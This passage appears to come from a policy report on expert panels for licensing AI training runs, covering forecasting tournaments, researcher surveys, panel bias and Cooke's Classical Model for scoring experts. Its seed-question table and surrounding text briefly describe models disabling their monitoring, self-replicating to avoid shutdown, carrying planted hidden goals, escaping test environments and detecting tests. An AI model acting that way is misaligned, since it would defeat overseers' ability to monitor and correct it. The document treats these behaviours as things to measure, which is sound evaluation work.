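The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They first gave private forecasts and then argued in teams on an online platform, with cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. Ezra Karger, who helped run it, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the AI specialists began at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%.

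Whether the two groups converged depends on the measure. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, almost entirely because the specialists' estimate fell, but that estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. Karger doubts that persuasion explains much of the change, since news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the specialists, and many of them dropped out. The change would still matter a great deal for a licensing rule. On a panel of ten, three specialists are enough for a refusal at the 2% limit if the private first answers are used, but it takes seven if the final answers are used. The regulator therefore has to say in advance which round counts.

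The specialists were not more pessimistic about every risk. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long record, at about 0.004%. They were also fairly close on when advanced AI would arrive (2046 for the specialists, 2060 for the superforecasters). They disagreed more about what would happen afterward. The specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

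Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer an explanation for the stalemate. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The paper argues that this pattern fits people who look for confirming evidence when any embarrassing correction is far off. It would also fit people who are right about a danger that gives little early warning, so it doesn't settle which group to believe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's earliest questions have since resolved, so the groups can be compared on near-term events but not on extinction.

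Participants may have failed to agree because they had too many topics to cover. The institute therefore held a smaller debate on AI alone in the spring of 2023, between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that, over eight weeks of reading, online argument and video calls, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk, rather than because of anything a sceptic had told them.

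With groups this far apart, the share of worried members at which the panel's average estimate reaches a 2% limit falls to 9.5%. A panel of ten with one worried member would refuse the run, with an average of 2.11%, but adding an eleventh member from the other group would lower the average to 1.93% and lead to approval.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The two sides also expected similar technology. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether outside evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

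Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The worried group estimated a 40% chance of a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, and the sceptics estimated 30%. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group had in mind what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived.

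An organiser should therefore not expect discussion to repair an unbalanced panel. The 2023 figures are also getting old. The sceptics said they would raise their estimates from 0.12% to 1% if evaluators found that AI could replicate and evade shutdown, which they thought very unlikely. AI agents have since broken out of test environments. This falls short of that condition, but it is close enough that a regulator should ask the sceptics for new estimates before relying on the old ones.

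### What thousands of AI researchers think

Surveys reach far more people, though each respondent spends minutes on the question instead of weeks. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in most versions of the question, and 10% in one. On one of the versions with a 5% median, the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A linear pool of those answers would therefore be more than three times the median.

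Wording had a moderate effect on the risk questions, where between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. It had a much larger effect on timing. Respondents expected an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. The answer format also affected the forecasts. When respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, their answers implied a wait of 17 years, compared with 34 when they gave probabilities for fixed years. A licensing question uses the fixed-year format, which produced the later forecasts. If experts who expect powerful AI later also see less danger in the next two years, this format may lower P.

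Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, which could in principle skew the result considerably. If the other 85% would have averaged 1%, the composition formula gives a mean for the whole population of 0.15 × 16.2% + 0.85 × 1%, or about 3.3%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* drew attention to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

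AI Impacts, the Berkeley group that runs the survey, gives a good reply in its *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so the headline figure did not come from people already interested in the subject. Among the groups that responded less often, women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, and people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of risk. These checks make a large bias unlikely, although they cannot show what people who never opened the email think.

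According to AI Impacts, the other large recent survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, had about 50% more respondents but a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but published the *FAQ* before the results.

### Where a panel's bias comes from

People often take up alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers intend, because they already think AI is dangerous. Their agreement about the danger is then weaker evidence than if they had entered the field for other reasons and changed their minds. None of these surveys tested this directly by recording people's estimates before they entered the field and again some years later. There is better evidence that events about AI risk attract people who are already worried. Before a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, on a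 question adapted from one that gave a 5% median among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, but also to changes in the wording and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

Laboratory staff have jobs and shares at stake. An employee with $2 million of stock would lose $200,000 if a refusal cut its value by a tenth. Abaluck argues that laboratories have too little incentive to reduce existential risk, but that argument is about companies and doesn't measure how financial interests affect individual forecasts. The available evidence does not show staff playing down the danger. In AI Impacts' survey, the medians for industry researchers and academics were both at least 5%. But nothing depended on those answers, whereas a panel member's answer might halt an employer's largest project. Interests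 can also bias people towards refusal. A competitor's staff gain from one, and a safety organisation may find it easier to raise money when people are frightened. Even honest people can find an argument more convincing because it suits their interests.

Many invited experts will decline, and not at random. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried specialists may have thought they had no time for a tournament, while three superforecasters declined because they did not believe the risks were serious. If those cases are typical, the specialists who took part were less worried than their peers and the superforecasters more worried than theirs, so the real gap in concern between the two groups is wider than the measured one. Experts also dropped out more often, at a rate of 51% compared with 19% for superforecasters, according to readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's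 *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Nominators tend to pick people they know. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 debate, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the debate's worried participants. That was reasonable because the organisers wanted able advocates for one side, but a regulator who filled a whole panel this way would get one community's view. The tournament's organisers also circulated invitations through their professional networks, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Nobody ran the same exercise with a second set of nominators, so it is unclear how much this difference in background changed the forecasts.

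Choosing famous people for the panel is no safer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe from eleven of them, ranging from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They were not all answering the same question, but only LeCun's estimate is below 10%, so any panel of two or more people from the list would average at least 5%, whatever the training run.

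The pool is also small, and its members share teachers, funders and arguments, so they may make the same mistakes. If every member's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then n members are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, a panel of twenty is worth 1.9 independent experts, and no panel of any size is worth more than two. Nobody can measure ρ for AI catastrophe, because that would require knowing the right answers. There are hints that it isn't small. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which might reflect a general temperament or a reasonable belief that the dangers are connected. In the 2023 debate, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds.

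A forecast of what other experts will say is easily mistaken for a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a standing panel of experts. Its average member expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. According to a comment about *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first described the 23% as the scenario's probability and corrected the wording after critics objected.

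### Remedies

Quotas by opinion would stop one camp from taking every seat, but whoever writes the quota chooses s. An even split between the tournament's two groups gives 1.69%, which would mean approval, and we have no neutral population against which to check whether an even split is right. Quotas by employer and discipline are better because they don't depend on the members' answers. A rule might allow at most one member per company or major funder and require specialists in computer security and emergency response as well as machine learning.

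Published criteria make the selection easier to check. Karger called the tournament's recruitment "somewhat ad hoc" and would have preferred to sample from a well-defined list of perhaps 2,000 people. AI Impacts already works this way, writing to every author it can find in its six venues. A regulator could publish a similar list and draw names by lot, under written criteria like those nuclear regulators use. A lottery would prevent favouritism, but the decision could still depend on who was drawn. If half of a large pool thinks like the tournament's specialists and half like its superforecasters, about 17% of ten-member panels will contain the at least seven specialists needed to refuse a run that the other panels would approve. With forty members, the chance of a refusal is still about 8%. Drawing a fixed number from each discipline would reduce this variation further, if opinions differ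 mainly between disciplines.

Disclosing panel members' interests takes little effort and lets outsiders look for patterns, such as every member with shares in AI companies giving an answer under the limit, but it doesn't remove those interests. Members of the EU's scientific panel serve in a personal capacity, according to the European Commission, so they do not represent their employers, but an employer's success could still affect them.

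Recusal is a stronger remedy, but it deprives the panel of more expertise. Staff of the applicant company should clearly not vote, and the case for excluding its direct competitors' staff is nearly as good. But if the rule also excluded everyone with a grant from a foundation concerned about AI, hardly anyone with relevant knowledge would remain. A sensible compromise is to let laboratory staff give evidence and answer the panel's factual questions without contributing a p_i.

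Outside nomination could help if several bodies with different outlooks, such as a national academy, an engineering institution and a foreign safety institute, each filled some of the seats. If the regulator recorded who nominated whom, it could compare the estimates by nominator. The idea is plausible, but no one has yet tested it on AI risk.

Superforecasters have a record of accuracy and usually have no career in AI to protect, but their record comes mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve within a couple of years. Karger points out that there is very little research on whether anyone forecasts rare events well. He also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the superforecasters' and the specialists' estimates, since both could be too high or both too low. Adding superforecasters to a panel of worried specialists only to lower the average would therefore be a mistake.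 Karger advises running the decision separately with each group's numbers. If both lead to the same answer, the choice of members matters little, and if they don't, the official knows that the decision depends on which group to trust.

A simpler version of the same check is to recompute the result without each member in turn. On the invented panel, removing any one of the first four experts keeps P between 7.8% and 9.0%, so only removing the fifth reverses the refusal. That is a reason to examine the fifth expert's argument closely rather than discard it, because a lone dissenter may have noticed something the others missed.

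The check can also make a result look more robust than it is. The panel of seven specialists and three superforecasters averages 2.21%, and the average stays above 2% when any one member is removed, so the refusal looks secure. But replacing one specialist with a superforecaster lowers the average to 1.95%. The regulator should also recompute the result with members swapped, and with whole groups removed, such as everyone who shares a funder or a nominator.

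### AI models as panellists

AI models could join the panel, or replace it as in Abaluck's plan. The best public evidence of their forecasting skill comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that uses events whose outcomes are not yet known. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. In June 2026, Abaluck found that the best models of 2025–26 forecast about as well as the median forecaster from the general public, but still worse than superforecasters.

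The comparison is indirect because people had answered only the questions from July 2024. Abaluck connected the two periods using two older models that overlapped for six rounds, during which one was consistently better by about 0.015. Models have improved quickly since then, and the gap with the best people may now be smaller or gone.

Even a model that beats every superforecaster on this test might be poor at judging catastrophes. If an event has a true probability of 0.1%, a forecast of 1% is ten times too high, but it adds an average of only 0.000081 to the model's Brier score, less than a hundredth of the difference between the two older models. Abaluck accepts that the method needs validation on events closer to the danger, such as how much a new model can speed up the training of another, before anyone relies on it to forecast disasters.

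Models would also share errors to an extreme degree. Their developers train them on much of the same text, including the human experts' published estimates, so a model's answer may partly repeat a survey result. Copies of a single model are barely separate opinions. If a model answers 0.5%, adding twenty copies of it to the invented panel would lower P from 7.22% to 1.84% and turn the refusal into an approval, while adding it once would lower P only to 6.10%.

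Using models to judge models is also circular. The companies that want licences also build the strongest forecasters and decide how to train them, and a training method that causes one model to miss a danger may do the same to its successor. Using evaluators of different origins, as Abaluck suggests, would help, but only a few companies make models that are good enough. Until someone has tested models on questions closer to catastrophe, they are more useful outside the vote. The regulator could put the target question to several of them, excluding the applicant's, and ask the human panel to explain any large difference from their answers.

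## Seed questions and how experts are scored

Recomputing a panel's answer without each member in turn shows which expert the decision depends on, but not whether to trust that expert. Seed questions can help with this, because comparing each member's answers with the true ones shows how well that member described their uncertainty. In 1988 Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed a way to turn the results into weights for the experts. The method is called the Classical Model because, as in classical statistical testing, the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and checks it against data. Analysts have since used it in studies of volcanoes, invasive species, banking and nuclear accidents.

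### Counting where the true values fall

For each seed question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Suppose the question is what share of a hidden set of test tasks a new model will complete. An answer of 20%, 45% and 70% means that the expert sees a 5% chance of a result below 20%, an even chance of one below 45%, and a 5% chance of one above 70%. The three numbers divide the scale into four intervals, and the true value should fall in them with these probabilities:

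p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

A series of results can count heavily against such a statement, though no single result can prove it wrong. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give a simple version of the check. On ten seed questions, an expert should expect one true value to fall outside their 5th-to-95th percentile range. If the expert's percentiles are right, the chance of three or more falling outside is 7%, of four or more about 1%, and of five or more 0.2%.

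The full test uses all four intervals. If N is the number of seeds and s_1 to s_4 are the shares of true values that fell in each interval, the analyst calculates:

2N·I(s,p) = 2N × [s_1 ln(s_1/p_1) + s_2 ln(s_2/p_2) + s_3 ln(s_3/p_3) + s_4 ln(s_4/p_4)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty interval contributes zero. The result is zero when the observed shares equal the stated probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. If the expert's percentiles are right, the seeds are independent and N is large, the result follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how often chance alone produces a mismatch of a given size. It has three degrees of freedom because the four shares add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the percentiles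 are right.

Take two experts who each answer ten seeds:

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2N·I(s,p) | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |

For A, the sum is 20 × [2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45)] = 2.11. For B, it is 20 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)] = 15.01. Six of the ten true values fell outside B's 90% ranges, when only one was expected to. A's score is about 305 times B's.

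A loses some credit because none of the true values fell outside A's ranges. The best possible score on ten seeds is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, and a perfect 1 requires at least twenty seeds. With so few questions, the test penalizes overconfidence much more than excessive caution. If A kept getting half the true values on each side of the median and none outside the range, the score would still be 0.24 after twenty seeds and would fall to 0.015 after fifty.

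Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into moderate differences in score. They describe two experts who gave identical 5th and 95th percentiles on ten seeds. One scores 0.83, but the other scores only 0.39 because four of their medians were exactly right, and the formula counts an exact hit as falling in the lower interval. Luck also matters, since one extra surprise, changing the counts from 1, 4, 4, 1 to 2, 4, 3, 1, lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.31. In simulations, Hanea and Nane also found that the chi-squared curve fits poorly at ten seeds and well at a hundred, which no panel would have time to answer. They advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good, but the weights are still proportional to the score itself.

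Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 and found that only 87 of about 320 experts reached a score of 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. The experts were established specialists answering questions about their own fields. About a fifth of the panels had no member above 0.05, so a regulator could convene five respected people and find that none passes.

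### Information, weights and the cutoff

An expert could avoid surprises by giving enormous ranges, so the Classical Model also rewards narrow ones. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one over the whole plausible range. If r_k is the share of that range that interval k covers, the score for one question is:

I = p_1 ln(p_1/r_1) + p_2 ln(p_2/r_2) + p_3 ln(p_3/r_3) + p_4 ln(p_4/r_4)

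For a percentage, the range can be 0 to 100. On that range, an expert who answers 30%, 50% and 70% scores 0.55, and one who answers 45%, 50% and 55% scores 1.76. For other quantities, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. When the answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale. The analyst then averages each expert's scores over all the seeds.

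The combined score is statistical accuracy multiplied by information, and each expert's weight is their share of the panel's total. If A always gave the wide range in this example and B the narrow one, A would have a combined score of 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.303 and B 0.0018 × 1.76 = 0.0032, so A would get 99% of the weight. B's ranges are a quarter as wide as A's, but this only triples B's information score, while A's accuracy score is 305 times higher. The designers intended accuracy to outweigh information. Within a study, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

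When experts have similar accuracy, their information scores can still determine who gets more weight. In a fictional example from TU Delft's *3.7.3 The calibration score of the DM (2)*, one expert has an accuracy of 0.608 and an information score of 0.558, and another has 0.327 and 1.354. The second gets 57% of the weight and the first 43%. A third expert, with an accuracy of 0.00004, gets almost no weight.

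The effect on a licensing decision can be large. Suppose everyone on the invented panel has the same information score. If the first four members have A's accuracy and the fifth, who puts the risk at 30%, has B's, the fifth member's weight is 0.08%. P then falls from 7.22% to 1.55%, so the regulator approves the run. If the fifth has A's accuracy and the other four have B's, P is 29.6%, almost twenty times as high, although the two cases differ only in how the members scored on ten questions about other matters.

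The last part of the formula is a cutoff, often written α. An expert whose accuracy score is below it gets no weight. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that the scoring rule needs some cutoff to be "asymptotically strictly proper", which means that over a long series of questions, experts can maximise their expected weight only by stating what they believe. The theory doesn't determine where to put the cutoff. Analysts usually try each expert's accuracy score as the cutoff. For each one, they pool the remaining experts' answers and score the pooled answer on the seeds as if it came from another expert. They then keep the cutoff that gives the highest combined score.

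This procedure often gives one expert all the weight, as it did in 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed. Sometimes only that expert had done well, but more often adding a second would not have improved the pooled score. Hanea and Nane point out that experts with no weight still help to set the plausible range of each quantity. They have no such influence on the probability of a single event, which always lies between 0 and 1. If the top scorer on the invented panel received all the weight, P would be that person's estimate, anywhere from 0.01% to 30%. A regulator who wants to avoid relying on one expert can fix a low cutoff in advance, such as 0.01, and accept a lower pooled score on the seed questions.

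### What makes a good seed question

Seed questions need to come from the experts' own field. When Cooke and his colleagues tested general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, experts did no better than other people, and their results did not predict how they would do on questions in their field. Experts should also have to estimate the answer from what they know, combining several sources of uncertainty, rather than recall it.

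Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by subject and timing. The best seeds are about the same subject as the target question and have no answer yet when the experts respond. Past results from the same subject are acceptable, as are future results from a neighbouring one. Past results from a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

Colson and Cooke describe a study with the best kind of seeds, in which Rothlisberger and colleagues (2012) estimated the damage from species that ocean-going ships had brought into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered thirteen seed questions about 2006, including the weight of fish landed, the days spent sport fishing and the costs to users of raw water. The American wildlife and geological agencies later published the true values. The target questions asked about the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been if the St Lawrence Seaway had never opened.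 Nobody can observe the lakes without the Seaway, just as a regulator who approves a training run can't observe what would have followed a refusal. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and only two of the nine received any weight.

Finding seed questions takes work, and the people who do it cannot then sit on the panel. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, thank three outside research institutes, including Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, for helping to develop the seed questions for a joint European and American study of nuclear accidents, carried out in the 1990s. If a panel combines disciplines, the seeds should cover each one, or they will favour whichever discipline supplied the most questions.

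Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane recommend at least fifteen for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions, though they base this on experience, not on a study of how experts tire. The same number of seeds also tests an expert less well if the seeds are not independent. Suppose AI progress speeds up unexpectedly and pushes four of ten benchmark results above an expert's 95th percentile, while the other six split evenly around the median. The expert's accuracy score falls to 0.008, although all four misses come from one mistake. A licensing panel should therefore draw its seeds from different laboratories, kinds of test and causes of failure.

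The form of the question is a harder problem for a licence, which needs the probability of one event, while the usual seeds ask for percentiles of a quantity. Hanea and Nane argue that seeds should have exactly the same form as the target, and cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Cooke's original method has a version in which experts sort events into probability bins such as 10% and 20%, but hardly anyone has used it and it needs many more seeds. The regulator could instead use the frequency format and ask for percentiles of the number of catastrophes in 10,000 similar runs. This would match the usual seeds, but some experts may find it a strange way to think about a single project.

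### Candidate seeds for alignment researchers

The draft seed questions below are for a panel judging the risk of loss of control. The experts would give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each.

| Draft question | Relevance | Secrecy | Speed | How soon it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unpublished evaluation.** What percentage of 300 sealed hacking tasks will the latest saved copy of the model complete? | Measures what the model can do, not what it will do | The developer's staff and contractors may know early results | Days to weeks | Within months, when a stronger model arrives |
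| **Safety test.** In what percentage of 2,000 staged opportunities will the model try to switch off its monitoring? | Close to the target, if the model behaves in tests as it does in use | The scenarios must stay secret, but the percentage can be published | Weeks | Quickly, because developers correct the failures they find |
| **Planted flaws.** An outside team trains a hidden goal into 40 copies of a model. What percentage will auditors identify within ten working days? | Tests whether oversight works, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones | Only the outside team knows the flaws | One or two months | Slowly, until models or auditing methods change |
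| **Incident count.** How many critical safety incidents will developers report to California next quarter? | Concerns real events, but also depends on how willing companies are to report | Individual reports may be confidential, but a total reveals little | Three months or more | Slowly, while the legal definition stays the same |

The planted-flaw question looks the most useful because it tests knowledge that a licensing panel needs, and a regulator can produce new examples at any time. Incident counts are the least suitable for a single application because they would arrive after a 60 to 90 day wait had ended. A standing panel could still forecast them every quarter and build up a record between applications. Benchmark scores and release dates, which Abaluck's forecasting programs would also predict, are easier to collect but less closely related to the danger.

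Test results are easiest to keep secret if the testers run their tests after the interviews. No panel member can then know a result in advance, and the seed questions become predictions, which Hanea and Nane prefer. They also recommend publishing all the questions afterwards. For safety tests, the regulator would have to publish only the general design and the result, since a full description could help attackers or let the next developer train its model to pass.

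Small counts and very low rates make it hard for experts to state a 5th percentile. Hanea and Nane give the example of ten coral reefs, where an expert's best guess is that one will become diseased. The only lower number available for the 5th percentile is zero, which would imply a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. The same problem arises if a model tries to disable its monitoring in almost none of the staged opportunities. Tests with mid-range results distinguish between experts better, but the rare failures may be the ones that matter in a catastrophe. A regulator could reduce this conflict by running many thousands of trials or by testing models with weaker safeguards.

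Seed questions based on old results can also mislead. A researcher who judged last year's models well may have learned habits that fail on a model that can recognise when it is being tested. The regulator should therefore replace most of the seed questions for each application, even though this makes it harder to follow an expert's record over time.

Some steps on the path to disaster have no seed questions. In the earlier four-step example, evaluations provide evidence on whether the model can defeat its containment, safety tests on whether it acts against its operators, and planted flaws on whether monitoring would catch it. But no one has data on the fourth step, whether outsiders could contain an escaped model before a million people die.

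### Near-term skill and the risk of catastrophe

The main objection to scoring experts at all comes from this gap, and is that someone may be excellent at predicting test results and have no special insight into catastrophe. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, an online post from a project to map the arguments about AI risk, notes that many elicitations have the advantages of concrete questions and near-term answers, which it describes as "mostly absent" in AI safety. The project therefore set out to understand the experts' disagreements before asking for numbers.

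The method's developers acknowledge such limits. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, write that everything depends on whether people judge performance on the seeds to be relevant to the target. Their example is a chemical's toxicity in humans, which nobody will measure by experiment, though measurements in other species provide relevant seeds. If no such seeds exist, they advise giving up the goal of "rational consensus", in which all parties commit in advance to a scientific method and accept its result. The analyst can then only survey the range of opinion or balance the interest groups. For AI, minor containment failures might serve as seeds, but no one has established how to extrapolate from them to a disaster.

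The best direct evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about near-term events as well as extinction. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored participants on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of the year. Those 38 questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules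 of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
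| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

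A regulator could get almost any weights from these results by choosing which questions to use as seeds. If the four AI outcomes were independent, they would favour the specialists' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. Weighting the two groups' median estimates of extinction risk from AI, 3% and 0.38%, by that ratio gives 2.96%, so a regulator with a 2% limit would refuse the training run. Equal weights, which the near-identical accuracy over all 38 questions would support, give 1.69%, so the regulator would approve it. The ratio should be far lower than 65 to 1 because all four outcomes reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress, but nobody knows how much lower.

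Accuracy on the near-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, which is the most important finding for a licence. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently hold either the alarmed or the relaxed view. If that is also true of a licensing panel, performance weights will not raise or lower P on average, but they will make it more erratic, because fewer people determine it. If the model gives all the weight to one member of the invented panel, and each is equally likely to be chosen, the average result is still 7.22%, but the regulator approves the run three times in five, whereas it would always refuse under equal weights.

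This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The participants differed little in accuracy, and a measure that barely varies cannot correlate strongly with anything. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts no change would do well on them and would probably give a very low probability of catastrophe, without having thought about either. The tournament also scored the accuracy of forecasts, which differs from statistical accuracy in Cooke's sense. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

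### Testing honesty about uncertainty

Cooke replies that seeds do not have to measure foresight. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), he calls the claim that seeds can't represent the target questions "just a bald assumption." He asks whether you would give equal weight on the target to an expert who was accurate and informative on the seeds and one who was massively overconfident. Anyone who would has decided that the seeds failed. On this view, the seeds test whether people know how much they don't know, a habit that should carry over between subjects better than any particular knowledge does.

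Cooke cites some support for this from Lin and Bier, who found that the differences in accuracy between experts were too large for chance to explain. The reply is also persuasive about the worst performers. Expert B said a true value would fall outside the range one time in ten, but it happened six times. If B now puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000, a regulator has good reason to doubt that B can tell such a chance from one in a hundred.

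The reply is much weaker when two experts both score well on the seed questions. They may be equally well calibrated there, yet one puts the risk at 0.1% and the other at 5% because they disagree about how a very capable model would behave. Their scores give no way to tell who is right. Colson and Cooke themselves note that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, and a catastrophe would depend on the behaviour of companies, attackers and governments as well as the model's.

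The usual seeds also test nothing more extreme than a 5% chance. If an expert calls certain events one-in-a-thousand, an analyst would need about 3,000 of them, none of which happened, to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. Fifteen seeds can give a regulator grounds to exclude B, but very little basis for giving one careful expert twice the weight of another.

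## Performance weights against equal weights: the test results

Once a regulator has scored its panel on seed questions, it has to decide whether to use the scores to weight the experts' answers. Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether performance weights give a better combined estimate than equal weights, and much of the argument is about how to test the two methods.

### Testing without the answers

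Researchers can rarely check which pool did better on the target questions, because people usually consult experts about quantities that nobody can measure in time. Cooke and Goossens describe an exception, a study of Dutch office rents in which the target rents became known a year later. Performance weighting put all the weight on one portfolio manager. Over 31 quantities, 15 of them targets, the performance-weighted pool had a statistical accuracy of 0.82, against 0.005 for equal weights. But the medians of the equally weighted pool were slightly closer to the true rents, so an investor who only wanted a best guess would have done a little better with equal weights.

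In most studies, the seed questions have to both set the weights and test them. Colson and Cooke (2017) explain how to do this in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. The analyst holds back some of the seeds, calculates weights from the rest, and scores both pools on the seeds held back. The analyst then repeats this with other splits and averages the results. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to hold back two.

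Without this precaution, performance weights look better than they are, because the analyst has chosen them to score well on the same questions used to test them. In the study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, the combined score (statistical accuracy multiplied by information) was more than ten times as high with performance weights as with equal weights when both pools were scored on all thirteen seeds. When Colson and Cooke held back about a fifth of the seeds, the advantage shrank to 2%.

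Holding back more questions gives a better test but worse weights, since fewer seeds remain to tell the experts apart. Holding back only two makes each test crude. If both true values fall inside the pool's 90% ranges, on opposite sides of the median, the pool's statistical accuracy is 0.94. If they fall on the same side, it is 0.36. If one value falls outside its range, the accuracy is 0.19, and if both do, it is below 0.03. Such results are informative only when averaged over many divisions and studies.

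### From 45 studies to 49

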